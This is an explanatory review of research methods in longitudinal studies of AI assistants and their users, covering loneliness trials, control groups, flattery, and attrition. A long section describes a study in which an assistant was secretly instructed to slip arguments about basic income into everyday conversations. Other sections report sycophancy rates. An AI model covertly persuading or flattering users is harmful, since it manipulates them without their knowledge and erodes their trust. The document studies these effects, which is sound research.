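The lottery decided who got a personalised assistant, so the researchers can treat differences between the groups as effects of personalisation. But everyone had five conversations, so the change from day one to day five has no comparison group. Some of that change may come from answering the same questions every evening. A group that answered the daily questions without having the conversations would have shown how much.

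### Assigned use and chosen use

The randomly assigned conditions in Fang's trial had no significant effect on loneliness. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, but this is only a correlation because the trial didn't randomly assign how much people talked to the assistant.

Suppose Marta and Daniel had both taken part and been assigned by lottery to type about personal topics. In the second week, Marta quarrels with her brother and he stops returning her calls. She talks to the chatbot for forty minutes a night, while Daniel talks to it for five, and she ends the month lonelier than he does. The quarrel explains both her long chats and her loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely each of them was at the start, as the equation does, wouldn't account for the quarrel, because it happened later.

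The same goes for anything else that happens after random assignment. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analyzed the conversations from this trial and found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI for personal matters afterwards. But a chatbot validates feelings mostly when people express them, and people who share their feelings freely with a chatbot may already have started to like it more.

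To explain why the sycophantic assistant became a rival to friends, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 59% of the effect to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to good mood. The shares total more than 100% because people who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and enjoy it. The experiment didn't randomly assign any of these three factors, so the figures suggest that they contributed to the effect but don't establish it.

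In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Companion use had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, and Guingrich and Graziano propose this perception as the mechanism. But participants judged for themselves whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships, and someone who thinks of Replika as a person may be more inclined to say that it made a difference.

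To learn what heavy use does, researchers have to assign how much people use an assistant. Fréget and colleagues told half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, and the rest to carry on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget and colleagues report that the chats made people lonelier and less satisfied with life, and that people ate more dinners alone.

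Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for the help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT.

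These results don't necessarily conflict with Fang's null finding, because everyone in Fang's trial used ChatGPT every day. If daily use increased loneliness equally in all nine groups, comparing the groups would not reveal the increase.

A weakness of trials of access is that participants know what they have been told to do, whereas Ibrahim's participants didn't know which version they had. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. Giving the control group a one-day break helps a little, because both groups have then signed up to abstain and tried it. Reports of behaviour, such as dinners eaten alone, are also less easily biased by such expectations than ratings of loneliness, though participants still have to report their behaviour honestly.

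Trials that give people an assistant also study different people from trials that take one away. Fréget's instruction changed the habits of many who would never have discussed their feelings with a chatbot, while Zhao's participants were already users. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, 944 people first said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and a lottery then gave them one or the other for five minutes. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it no higher than a human, even though the AI's replies were equally empathetic by an automated measure. A trial that ignores people's preferences averages over both groups, so the average effect could be near zero even if the assistant has a large effect, good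 or bad, on the people who seek it out.

Preferences can themselves change. After the five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues looked for the same shift in the month-long trial:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI for personal issues, before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
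| Whatever they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

This is an effect of an assigned condition, in the same trial where assignment had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. However, with about 327 people in each group, chance would produce starting figures this far apart in fewer than one in a hundred trials. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, and the personal topics may have led people who disliked confiding in an AI to drop out. Shi and colleagues still found the shift after adjusting for people's initial preferences, but those who stayed in the personal group may also have been the easiest to win over.

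### What to compare the assistant with

Any effect is a difference from something, and the choice of control group decides from what. Suppose a trial ends with these averages for confidence with money, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Group | Average | Lead of the sycophantic group | What could explain the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 50 | 8 | Flattery, an assistant's other qualities, putting worries into words, or having a daily task |
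| Word games | 51 | 7 | Flattery, an assistant's other qualities, or putting worries into words |
| Journaling | 55 | 3 | Flattery or an assistant's other qualities |
| Neutral assistant | 56 | 2 | Flattery |
| Sycophantic assistant | 58 | – | – |

The same assistant can have an effect of 8 points when compared with no app and 2 points when compared with a version that lacks one feature. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who wants to know whether people are better off with the app needs the first. The second measures only the effect of that feature.

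Fréget and colleagues compared people who chatted with an AI with people who had no task, which is the right comparison for judging advice like "talk to an AI every day if you're lonely". But the instruction to chat also made people think about their feelings and worries daily for a month. Such brooding could make someone lonelier with or without an AI, and the researchers had named rumination as a possible mechanism before the trial. A group that wrote about the same matters in a notebook would have tested this possibility. People with no task are also free to use AI. In the five-week study by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, the comparison group of 60 used the internet and AI as they normally did, so the study compared more AI use with less.

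Guingrich and Graziano found no overall difference between people assigned to use a chatbot and a control group assigned to play word games. The games occupied the control group for ten minutes a day and involved language, but not companionship or self-disclosure. With 183 people, the margin of error is around 0.3 standard deviations before adjusting for starting scores, so the chatbot could still have had a modest effect in either direction.

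UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which is a poor result given how little work it takes to write one sentence a day.

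The small trial in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* also used journaling, but each of its 52 students spent five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, in random order with a weekend between. Their self-esteem was higher after the journaling than after the chats. Journaling may have raised self-esteem while the chats lowered it, had no effect, or raised it less. The researchers can't tell which, because they took no measurement at the start. A third week with no task, or just a survey on the first day, would have narrowed this down.

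Even answering a questionnaire can have an effect. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people either had one session with a chatbot designed to reframe their beliefs about a breakup or answered survey questions without it. In the chatbot group, 61.7% reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19.3% in the survey group. Without the survey group, the researchers might have attributed all of the chatbot group's insights to the chatbot.

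A neutral assistant is the best comparison for studying flattery, but a difference between the two groups doesn't show which one changed. In Ibrahim's trial, the sycophantic assistant may have made people less content with their social lives, or the neutral one may have made them more content. The trial also included people with no assistant, but they answered only the first and last surveys, so they can't be used as a comparison for the weekly measures. The neutral version also differs from what most people use at home, since the researchers had to remove approval from its replies. The same is largely true of the colder versions that Kirk and colleagues built.

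In Kirk's trial, whether emotional conversations appear harmful depends on the comparison group. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Compared with people who had only one conversation, however, they were no worse off, while the policy group was 0.09 SD better off. On this reading, emotional conversations did no harm, but people would have benefited more from spending the time discussing policy. This second comparison is weaker than the first because people were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation trial.

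### Assigned topics and paid sessions

Participants in these trials often discuss assigned topics, whereas Marta talks about her brother because she is worried about him. In Akbulut's trial, the assistant opened each conversation with the day's topic. In Ibrahim's, the researchers chose 16 topics involving situations where a person might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is most likely to matter in those situations, so choosing them is a sensible way to find an effect, but the result doesn't apply to a month of ordinary use, most of which concerns recipes, emails and homework.

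Assigned topics can also matter too little to participants. A participant with a happy family life who has to discuss "repairing strained relationships" will probably bring up a minor grievance, and she has little reason to change her mind about it. Assigning topics may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how often an assistant touches on delicate subjects and underestimate its effect when a subject is pressing.

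Payment affects who keeps using the assistant. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants $110 for the full three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues added a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, each with at least seven turns of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a day. Outside a trial, people who find an assistant cloying stop using it, while people who love it use it late into the night. Payment keeps the people who would have quit but has little effect on the enthusiasts, so every participant gets a similar, moderate amount of use. This helps researchers estimate an average effect, but it obscures the effects on heavy users, the group people worry about most.

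Researchers can give up some control to make an experiment more like ordinary life. Fréget's participants chose their own AI and their own personal topics, but the research team did not see what they discussed and relied on them to report how many days they had complied. Velez and colleagues let people use an assistant for whatever they liked during eight weeks of covert persuasion.

### A study chatbot and people's own companions

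Most of these trials use a chatbot that participants have never used. Someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot for a year may react quite differently to it than to an unfamiliar one supplied by a university.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions about how they saw them, including how capable of thinking and acting the companion seemed and how much they felt a mutual connection. Of these people, 110 then talked to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks and answered the same kinds of questions about it after each session. At first they saw Study Bot differently from their own companion, but from the third week on, their views of it moved significantly closer to their views of their companion.

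Hwang and colleagues take this as support for using study chatbots in companionship research, since companies rarely share their data. The evidence is encouraging but has gaps. The researchers didn't assign anyone a companion, and all the participants were already used to relating to one. Those who thought their own companion had a mind of its own tended to think the same of Study Bot, a habit that newcomers wouldn't have. Participants also described their own companion only once, before the sessions began, so the study compares their changing view of Study Bot with an earlier view of their companion. And people could come to see two chatbots the same way even if only one influences their beliefs.

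If the result holds, it gives researchers a rough minimum length for a trial. A five-day trial like Akbulut's may end before the assistant feels familiar. But Study Bot's participants had only one session a week, so it's unclear whether they needed three weeks or just three conversations. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning some people to three sessions in one week and others to three sessions over three weeks.

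## How much influence reaches people in ordinary use

In most of the trials described so far, researchers arranged the conversations, so nearly all participants encountered the behaviour under study. In ordinary use, many people may never encounter it, so researchers need to measure exposure, which is how much of the behaviour each person encounters.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments take care of the first step by paying people to have the conversation. AI now does very well at the second. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

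*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters text messages from a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 1.7% of them replied and that at most a fifth of those who replied, or about one in 300 targeted voters, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

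Campaign texts come from a stranger, though, while people already pay attention to their own assistant. The assistant could make a political remark during a long conversation about a loan or a job. Velez and colleagues tested how much such remarks can influence people.

### The assistant and the lottery

Outside researchers can't rewrite ChatGPT's instructions for half of its users, so Velez and colleagues built their own assistant. It could search the web, hold spoken conversations and keep a history of past chats. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default. Participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks, and 28% did so at least once during the eight weeks of treatment. Participants could also upload a "handoff document" with preferences, instructions and past conversations from their previous assistant. The platform added this document to the system prompt, the hidden text an operator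 places before every conversation.

For about four weeks before the treatment, people got used to the assistant, completed paid tasks on it and answered weekly surveys. This gave the researchers several baseline answers per person. It also let them exclude inactive people before the lottery, so the exclusions couldn't make the groups differ. The results therefore apply to people who keep using an assistant once they have tried it.

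The researchers sorted 3,160 people into blocks of 20 with similar views on basic income, trust in the assistant and levels of use. Within each block, they randomly assigned nine people to the covert treatment (1,422 in total) and seven to the plain assistant (1,106). The other four (632) had the plain assistant for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. The group that had only the plain assistant also had a conversation during the final survey, but a non-persuasive one.

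From 5 August 2026, the covert group's assistant had an extra instruction to argue against each person's position on a basic income. It argued against a basic income with supporters and for one with opponents, and with people in the middle it argued a side set by the lottery. When a conversation was about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, it was supposed to add one or two sentences "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave the subject alone if there was no opening.

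Suppose Marta, who now supports a basic income, had been in this group and asked how to pay off her loan sooner. The assistant might have drawn up a repayment plan and then added that a monthly payment to everyone would be an expensive way to help people in debt.

The researchers wanted the assistant to raise the subject of a basic income equally often whether it was arguing for or against one. With their first draft, it did so in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for and 2 of 40 when arguing against. They rewrote the draft with an optimisation program until the rates were 30% and 23%. The gap widened again in the first week of real use, when 29% of the people due to hear arguments in favour encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those due to hear arguments against. Most of the covert group were supporters and so were due to hear arguments against, which lowered overall exposure.

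### Counting the exposure

During the eight weeks, participants held 202,521 conversations, or about 64 each. The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find conversations that could have led the assistant to raise basic income. Their figures allow a rough count for the average person in the covert group:

| Conversations over eight weeks | Average per person |
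|---|---|
| All conversations | about 64 |
| With an opening for basic income | about 18 |
| In which the assistant mentioned basic income | about 2 |
| In which it argued the side it was meant to argue | 1.2 |

The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. This was partly because users rarely raised it themselves. Everyday conversations still gave the assistant a fair number of chances to bring it up, but it took only about one in nine and would have taken more under a pushier instruction.

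Even this exposure was higher than it would have been if the researchers had not encouraged it. They paid people $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. Exposure was still building slowly until 9 September, when the researchers began placing a selected news story at the top of the assistant's daily digest. A week later they added suggested conversation starters. They chose both the stories and the starters to create openings for basic income to come up. All three groups received them, so the comparison between groups remains fair.

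The number of people counted as exposed also depends on the definition of exposure. A list of search terms easily finds mentions of basic income, and by that standard 60% of the covert group were exposed. But the assistant sometimes hedged or failed to argue its assigned side. Using a stricter classifier, which they had fixed before scoring any messages, the researchers found that 44% of the group had seen at least one real argument for the assigned side by the time the final survey opened. Researchers who chose between these definitions after seeing the results could make the effect per exposed person look larger or smaller.

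Figures for political use of commercial assistants vary even more. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower category, "politics and public record", which made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May. The share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May.

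Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Velez and colleagues ended their treatment on 28 September, so they missed the weeks when a covert instruction about an election would have had the most chances to take effect. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote on judges and ballot measures than in prominent races. Many voters have no firm opinion on these questions, so an assistant might sway them easily.

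### The effects on attitudes

After eight weeks, the covert group had moved 0.034 SD further toward the side its assistant argued than people with the plain assistant had. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.069. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.358 SD (0.305 to 0.412), roughly ten times as much. On a for-or-against question, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

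The weekly surveys showed no detectable growth in the effect. An effect that rose evenly to 0.034 SD would have gained only about 0.004 SD a week, which is far too little to detect with the weekly item. The surveys are still evidence against a steep build-up, in which eight weeks of remarks would have had a large combined effect.

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never received an argument. Comparing only those who did with the plain group would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who talk about money or work often enough for the assistant to make one may also be worried about their jobs.

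The researchers instead divided the intention-to-treat effect by the rise in exposure that the lottery caused. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Take 100 typical members of that group. About 51 met an argument because of their assignment, and the other 49 had much the same experience as they would have had with the plain assistant. If the average effect on the 51 is C and the effect on the others is zero, then

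intention-to-treat effect = 0.51 × C + 0.49 × 0

C = 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067

Velez and colleagues report a complier effect of 0.068 SD, calculated from unrounded figures, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. This is still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. If rarity had been the only problem, the 51 people would have moved by 0.36 SD each, and the whole group by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times what the researchers found.

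The calculation relies on two assumptions beyond a fair lottery. One is the exclusion restriction, which holds that assignment can change people's views only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. This is doubtful for people who saw only a hedged mention of basic income, because even that could prompt them to think about it. If hedged mentions also moved people toward the assigned side, the true effect of the arguments is smaller than 0.068.

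The other assumption, monotonicity, is that no one would have encountered an argument with the plain assistant but not with the covert one. This is easy to accept here because fewer than 1% of people with the plain assistant encountered one.

The complier effect of 0.068 SD is the combined effect of nearly three covert arguments, because people who had at least one persuasive conversation had an average of 1.212 / 0.444 = 2.7 of them.

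### Why the arguments did so little

In a typical covert conversation where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage over expert humans to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. An assistant that fits only one or two sentences of argument into its answer to a budgeting question loses most of that advantage.

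Timing also accounts for some of the gap. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but their last covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis of people who had an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. In this group, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD and the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the effect of an open conversation. Among people who had an opening within the last seven days, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.059 SD. Frequent users are more likely to have had a recent opening, so the pattern may partly reflect who they are, but it is what one would expect if the effects faded quickly.

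The side experiment on social media, which the researchers ran in July with 4,423 people, is better evidence of fading. The instruction to praise social media was secret, like the later one about basic income, but it applied to conversations that were actually about social media.

| Time of survey | Effect of praise compared with a balanced account (SD) |
|---|---|
| During the test | 0.173 |
| 3 weeks later | 0.101 |
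| 5 to 8 weeks later | 0.060 to 0.083 |
| About 9 weeks later | 0.027 |

The researchers also give the first figure as 0.168, using a slightly different standard deviation. The secret instruction therefore had a clear effect when people were discussing the subject anyway. Its effect on one belief was particularly persistent. People whose assistant had praised social media were less inclined to say that scientists consider it harmful for mental health, by 0.19 SD during the test and still by about 0.10 SD eight weeks later. It may be easier to leave people with a lasting impression of what experts think than to change what they approve of. But the researchers did not preregister this test, and one item out of five could stand out by chance.

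If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 SD after three weeks. That is still three times the complier effect of the covert arguments, so timing doesn't explain the whole gap.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure had a larger effect. They took each person's conversations from before the treatment, reran them through the assistant with the covert instruction, and counted how often it brought up basic income. Comparing people by how many arguments they had actually met would again have confused the effect of exposure with that of the habits that lead to it. People in the top third by this count went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. The effect on attitudes was no larger in the top third.

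The researchers suggest that a brief mention is too weak to do much, however often it occurs. But the third of participants with the most exposure had only about one more persuasive conversation than the third with the least. If every such conversation had the same effect, 0.034 SD from an average of 1.2 conversations works out to about 0.03 SD each, so the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. With only a third of the participants in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 SD. The test could have detected a strong relation between exposure and effect, but it can't distinguish a weak one from none. People who often talk about money may also have firmer views on basic income, which would hide an effect of their greater exposure.

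### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Their basis for this is unusually good because they measured covert and open persuasion with the same questions, on the same issue, among people from the same lottery. The naive forecast of 0.18 SD also shows that correcting a survey experiment for exposure isn't enough, because the message people meet in ordinary use is weaker.

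Several aspects of the experiment should have made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have strong feelings about a basic income, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers would expect smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. The payments and added features also increased the number of conversations and openings.

Other features of the experiment should have made persuasion harder. The researchers chose a mild instruction and did not train the models to be more persuasive, though a company could. People had used the assistant for only about four weeks when the arguments began. They also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive information. The experiment covered a single issue, while a company could tilt its assistant's answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could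 detect a broad tilt more easily, by regularly asking the assistant the same questions and watching for changes in its answers.

A company that pushed harder might also lose customers. Even with the mild instruction, people in the covert group were more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks, but they were being paid to use it.

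The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the final one but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. This saved money, but it means nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. A month later, one open conversation might still have had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks, or only three or four times.

The experiment gives good reason to think that a mild secret instruction on one issue has little effect over two months, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined company could do. A small effect can still do harm, since a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge.

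### Flattery and other unintended influence

Assistants can flatter people without being secretly instructed to, though on one estimate flattery is rarer than the arguments about basic income were. According to Anthropic, people seek personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations, and Claude is sycophantic in 9% of those, or about 0.5% of all conversations.

That figure leaves out praise for essays, business plans and ideas. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), human raters found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's answers to a set of test prompts and 18.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. GPT-5.4's rate was 49.6% on moral questions and zero on economics questions. The overall rates depend on the mix of subjects in the test prompts, so they don't show how often users encounter such praise.

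Some users also get much more flattery than others, which an average over all users doesn't show. If Marta talked about her brother twice a week for three months, she would have had 26 conversations about him, and six or seven would have been sycophantic at the 25% rate Anthropic reports for relationship guidance. By comparison, the average member of the covert group encountered an argument about basic income 1.2 times. Marta might have encountered less flattery with a newer model, since Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance.

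Severe cases are much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might disempower its user, for instance by endorsing a belief that others were persecuting them. It found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was substantially higher for subjects such as relationships. The study measured exposure but not what people believed afterwards, because it covered only the conversations.

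We can't infer much about flattery from the small effect of covert arguments, because the two differ in more than frequency. People have less reason to resist a flattering assistant, which agrees with their opinions, than the covert one, which contradicted them. Users may also welcome flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that might avoid covert persuasion for fear of losing customers would not have that reason to avoid flattery.

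Each flattering conversation may still have little effect. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Their three-week trial had much higher exposure, because the researchers designed the sycophantic assistant to affirm people in every conversation. The trial can't show what happens when flattery depends on the subject, as it does for Marta.

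Researchers could estimate how much influence reaches people in ordinary use by repeating the design of Velez and colleagues with a more and a less flattering assistant and no assigned topics. They would need a measure of exposure other than whether someone meets flattery at least once. Suppose one version flatters in 40% of conversations and the other in 10%. Over 64 conversations, practically everyone meets flattery at least once with either version, and random assignment to the more flattering one raises that share by only about 0.1 percentage points. Dividing an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by so small a rise would give an absurd complier effect of nearly 30 SD.

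Researchers could instead count flattering conversations. People would have about 26 with one version of the assistant and 6 with the other, and dividing 0.034 SD by the difference of roughly 19 (before rounding) gives 0.002 SD per conversation. This assumes that every flattering conversation counts equally, but praise for a cover letter is unlikely to matter as much as being told that one's brother is a manipulator.

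Velez and colleagues could write their questions in advance because they had chosen the subject of the arguments. Flattery is about whatever people bring up, so each person would need different questions. Researchers could base these on a diary the person keeps during the run-in.

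## Who drops out and which answers go missing

Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit people for their test of covert persuasion. About one in 700 began the first survey, and 2,566 people answered the last one about three months later.

Longitudinal studies lose data in four ways. Some people never join, some join and later leave (attrition), some stay but skip prompts or diary entries, and some tick answers without reading the questions. The share of prompts or entries a person completes is their compliance. Drexl's meta-analysis of EMA studies with young people examines acceptance, compliance and retention separately. Careless answers don't lower any of these figures because they count as completed.

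### People who never join

State voter files record party and past turnout, so Velez and colleagues could compare the people at each stage with all registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

| Stage | People | Democrats | Republicans | Voted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | – | 39.3% | 31.3% | 48.2% |
| Invited by email | 4.97 million | 43.1% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
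| Began the baseline survey | 7,099 | 48.9% | 18.1% | 54.8% |
| Finished it and enrolled | 4,423 | – | – | – |
| Entered the lottery | 3,160 | 51.5% | 16.4% | 61.0% |
| Answered the final survey | 2,566 | 51.1% | 16.7% | 62.5% |

The share of Republicans roughly halved. Part of the drop came before anyone could choose whether to take part, because the researchers could only invite people with a usable email address on file. More than half came when people decided whether to begin the survey. Party shares barely changed after the lottery.

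The shift in party probably matters less than it seems to. If covert arguments moved Democrats by 0.05 SD and everyone else by 0.02, the average effect would be 0.035 SD among the people in the lottery and 0.032 among all registered voters. A bigger worry is whatever leads one person in 700 to accept an emailed offer to try a new assistant. People who accept may be unusually curious about AI or have a lot of free time, and voter files don't record either.

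Small studies narrow their samples too. For the Glasgow diaries in *Generative Confidants*, 178 people expressed interest, 61 were eligible and 32 consented. The researchers excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so the diaries can't show how trust in an AI develops among people in psychiatric treatment.

### People who leave

Few studies of AI users have lasted a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about 12 months apart. Outside AI research, *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion* (Prochnow, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the TIME study, which prompted young Americans about their exercise, sleep and moods for a year.

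| Study | Length | Starting group | Remained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 1,107 at the first session | 999 | 90% |
| *Generative Confidants* | 2 weeks, then an interview | 32 who consented | 24 | 75% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 183 assigned | 155 | 85% |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,539 enrolled | 981 | 39% |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | 3,160 in the lottery | 2,566 | 81% |
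| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 with at least one survey | 979 | 46% |
| Prochnow and colleagues | 12 months | 246 fully enrolled | 123 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 1,182 at baseline | 439 | 37% |

Retention rates are hard to compare because researchers start counting at different points. Velez and colleagues kept 81% of the people in their lottery, but that is 58% of those who enrolled and 36% of those who began the baseline survey. Akbulut and colleagues kept 90% of the people who came to the first session, but 72% of those who had completed the intake questionnaire.

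People who drop out often do so early. Of the 28 who dropped out of Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 12 left before the day 7 survey and another 13 before the day 14 survey. Four weeks after the trial ended, 133 people answered a follow-up survey, which was 86% of those who had finished the trial and 73% of those who had started it.

In an experiment, unequal losses are a bigger problem than large ones. If both groups lose the same kinds of people, the comparison between them remains fair. But asking people to talk to a chatbot can make some of them leave. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial about vaccinating children against HPV, 39 and 33 people left the two chatbot groups within a single session after opening the survey, compared with 11 in the group that received no message and 9 in the group that received public health material. The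 people who left the trial had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start, so those who remained in the chatbot groups may have been slightly easier to persuade.

### Skipped prompts

*Ecological momentary assessment* (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2022), a meta-analysis of 477 articles, is the usual benchmark for EMA compliance. Average compliance was 79% and was higher in studies that paid participants, according to the summary in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* (Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues, 2026).

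In Bouchan and colleagues' own nine-day study, compliance averaged only 63.4% among 626 adults in Ireland, Germany, France and the Czech Republic. People had 15 minutes to respond to each prompt, and an answer counted only if they had completed at least two questions. Without that minimum, someone who tapped once to silence the reminders would have counted as compliant.

The average compliance rate across studies is a poor predictor of the rate in any one study. Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, found a pooled rate of 78.6% across 23 studies, but estimated that the rate in a new study could fall anywhere from 49% to 93%. Compliance also varies widely between people in the same study. Clark, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary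 assessment*, prompted 50 young people three times a day for 28 days. Participants answered 80% of prompts on average, but one answered only 38% and another answered all of them.

Compliance also tends to fall from week to week in four-week studies. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2022) reviewed 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more days and more prompts in total. The TIME study sent far more prompts than most, about 12 a day during four-day bursts every two weeks. Average compliance was 77%, but the number of participants fell from 246 to 228 after three months, 186 after six and 123 after twelve. Even if those 123 still answered 77% of their prompts, researchers were by then getting less than 40% of the answers that all 246 could have given.

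Participants in the TIME study were less likely to answer after reporting stress, after a short night's sleep, and when they were away from home, especially in shops, restaurants and sports facilities. The odds of an answer were more than three times as high if the phone's screen was already on.

This affects the comparison between Marta's answers after a chat and her answers at random moments. Ten minutes after her last message, when the post-chat prompt appears, she is often at home near her phone. When a random prompt appears, she may be in a supermarket, worrying about the bill, and ignore the prompt. If her confidence with money is lowest in such moments, the random prompts she does answer will make her look more confident than she usually is, and the chats will seem to help less than they do. In the European study, people were less likely to answer random prompts than prompts triggered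 by sitting, walking or running. The odds ratio was 0.79, which corresponds at these response rates to roughly 61% of random prompts and 66% of triggered ones.

### Careless answers

If one person in ten in each group answers at random, a true difference of 5 points between groups shrinks to 4.5. Careless answers also weaken associations within a person, because they add variation unrelated to anything in her life.

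Researchers look for such answers with attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer. A fifth of the TIME study's prompts included one, meant to be entertaining. Akbulut and colleagues also looked at patterns of answers, and before the first session they turned away 82 people who had left too many questions blank or had given nearly the same answer throughout.

A pattern like that can be sincere. Marta may give the same answer about a basic income eight weeks running because she hasn't changed her mind. Excluding people for carelessness after they have used the assistant can also unbalance the groups, in the same way as attrition, if a dull assistant makes people careless. Akbulut and colleagues removed another seven people for failing both attention checks in the trial itself, but seven out of 999 is too few to matter.

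### Disillusioned and absorbed users

The harm from missing answers depends on why they are missing. If Marta's battery dies at a random moment, the researchers lose only some precision.

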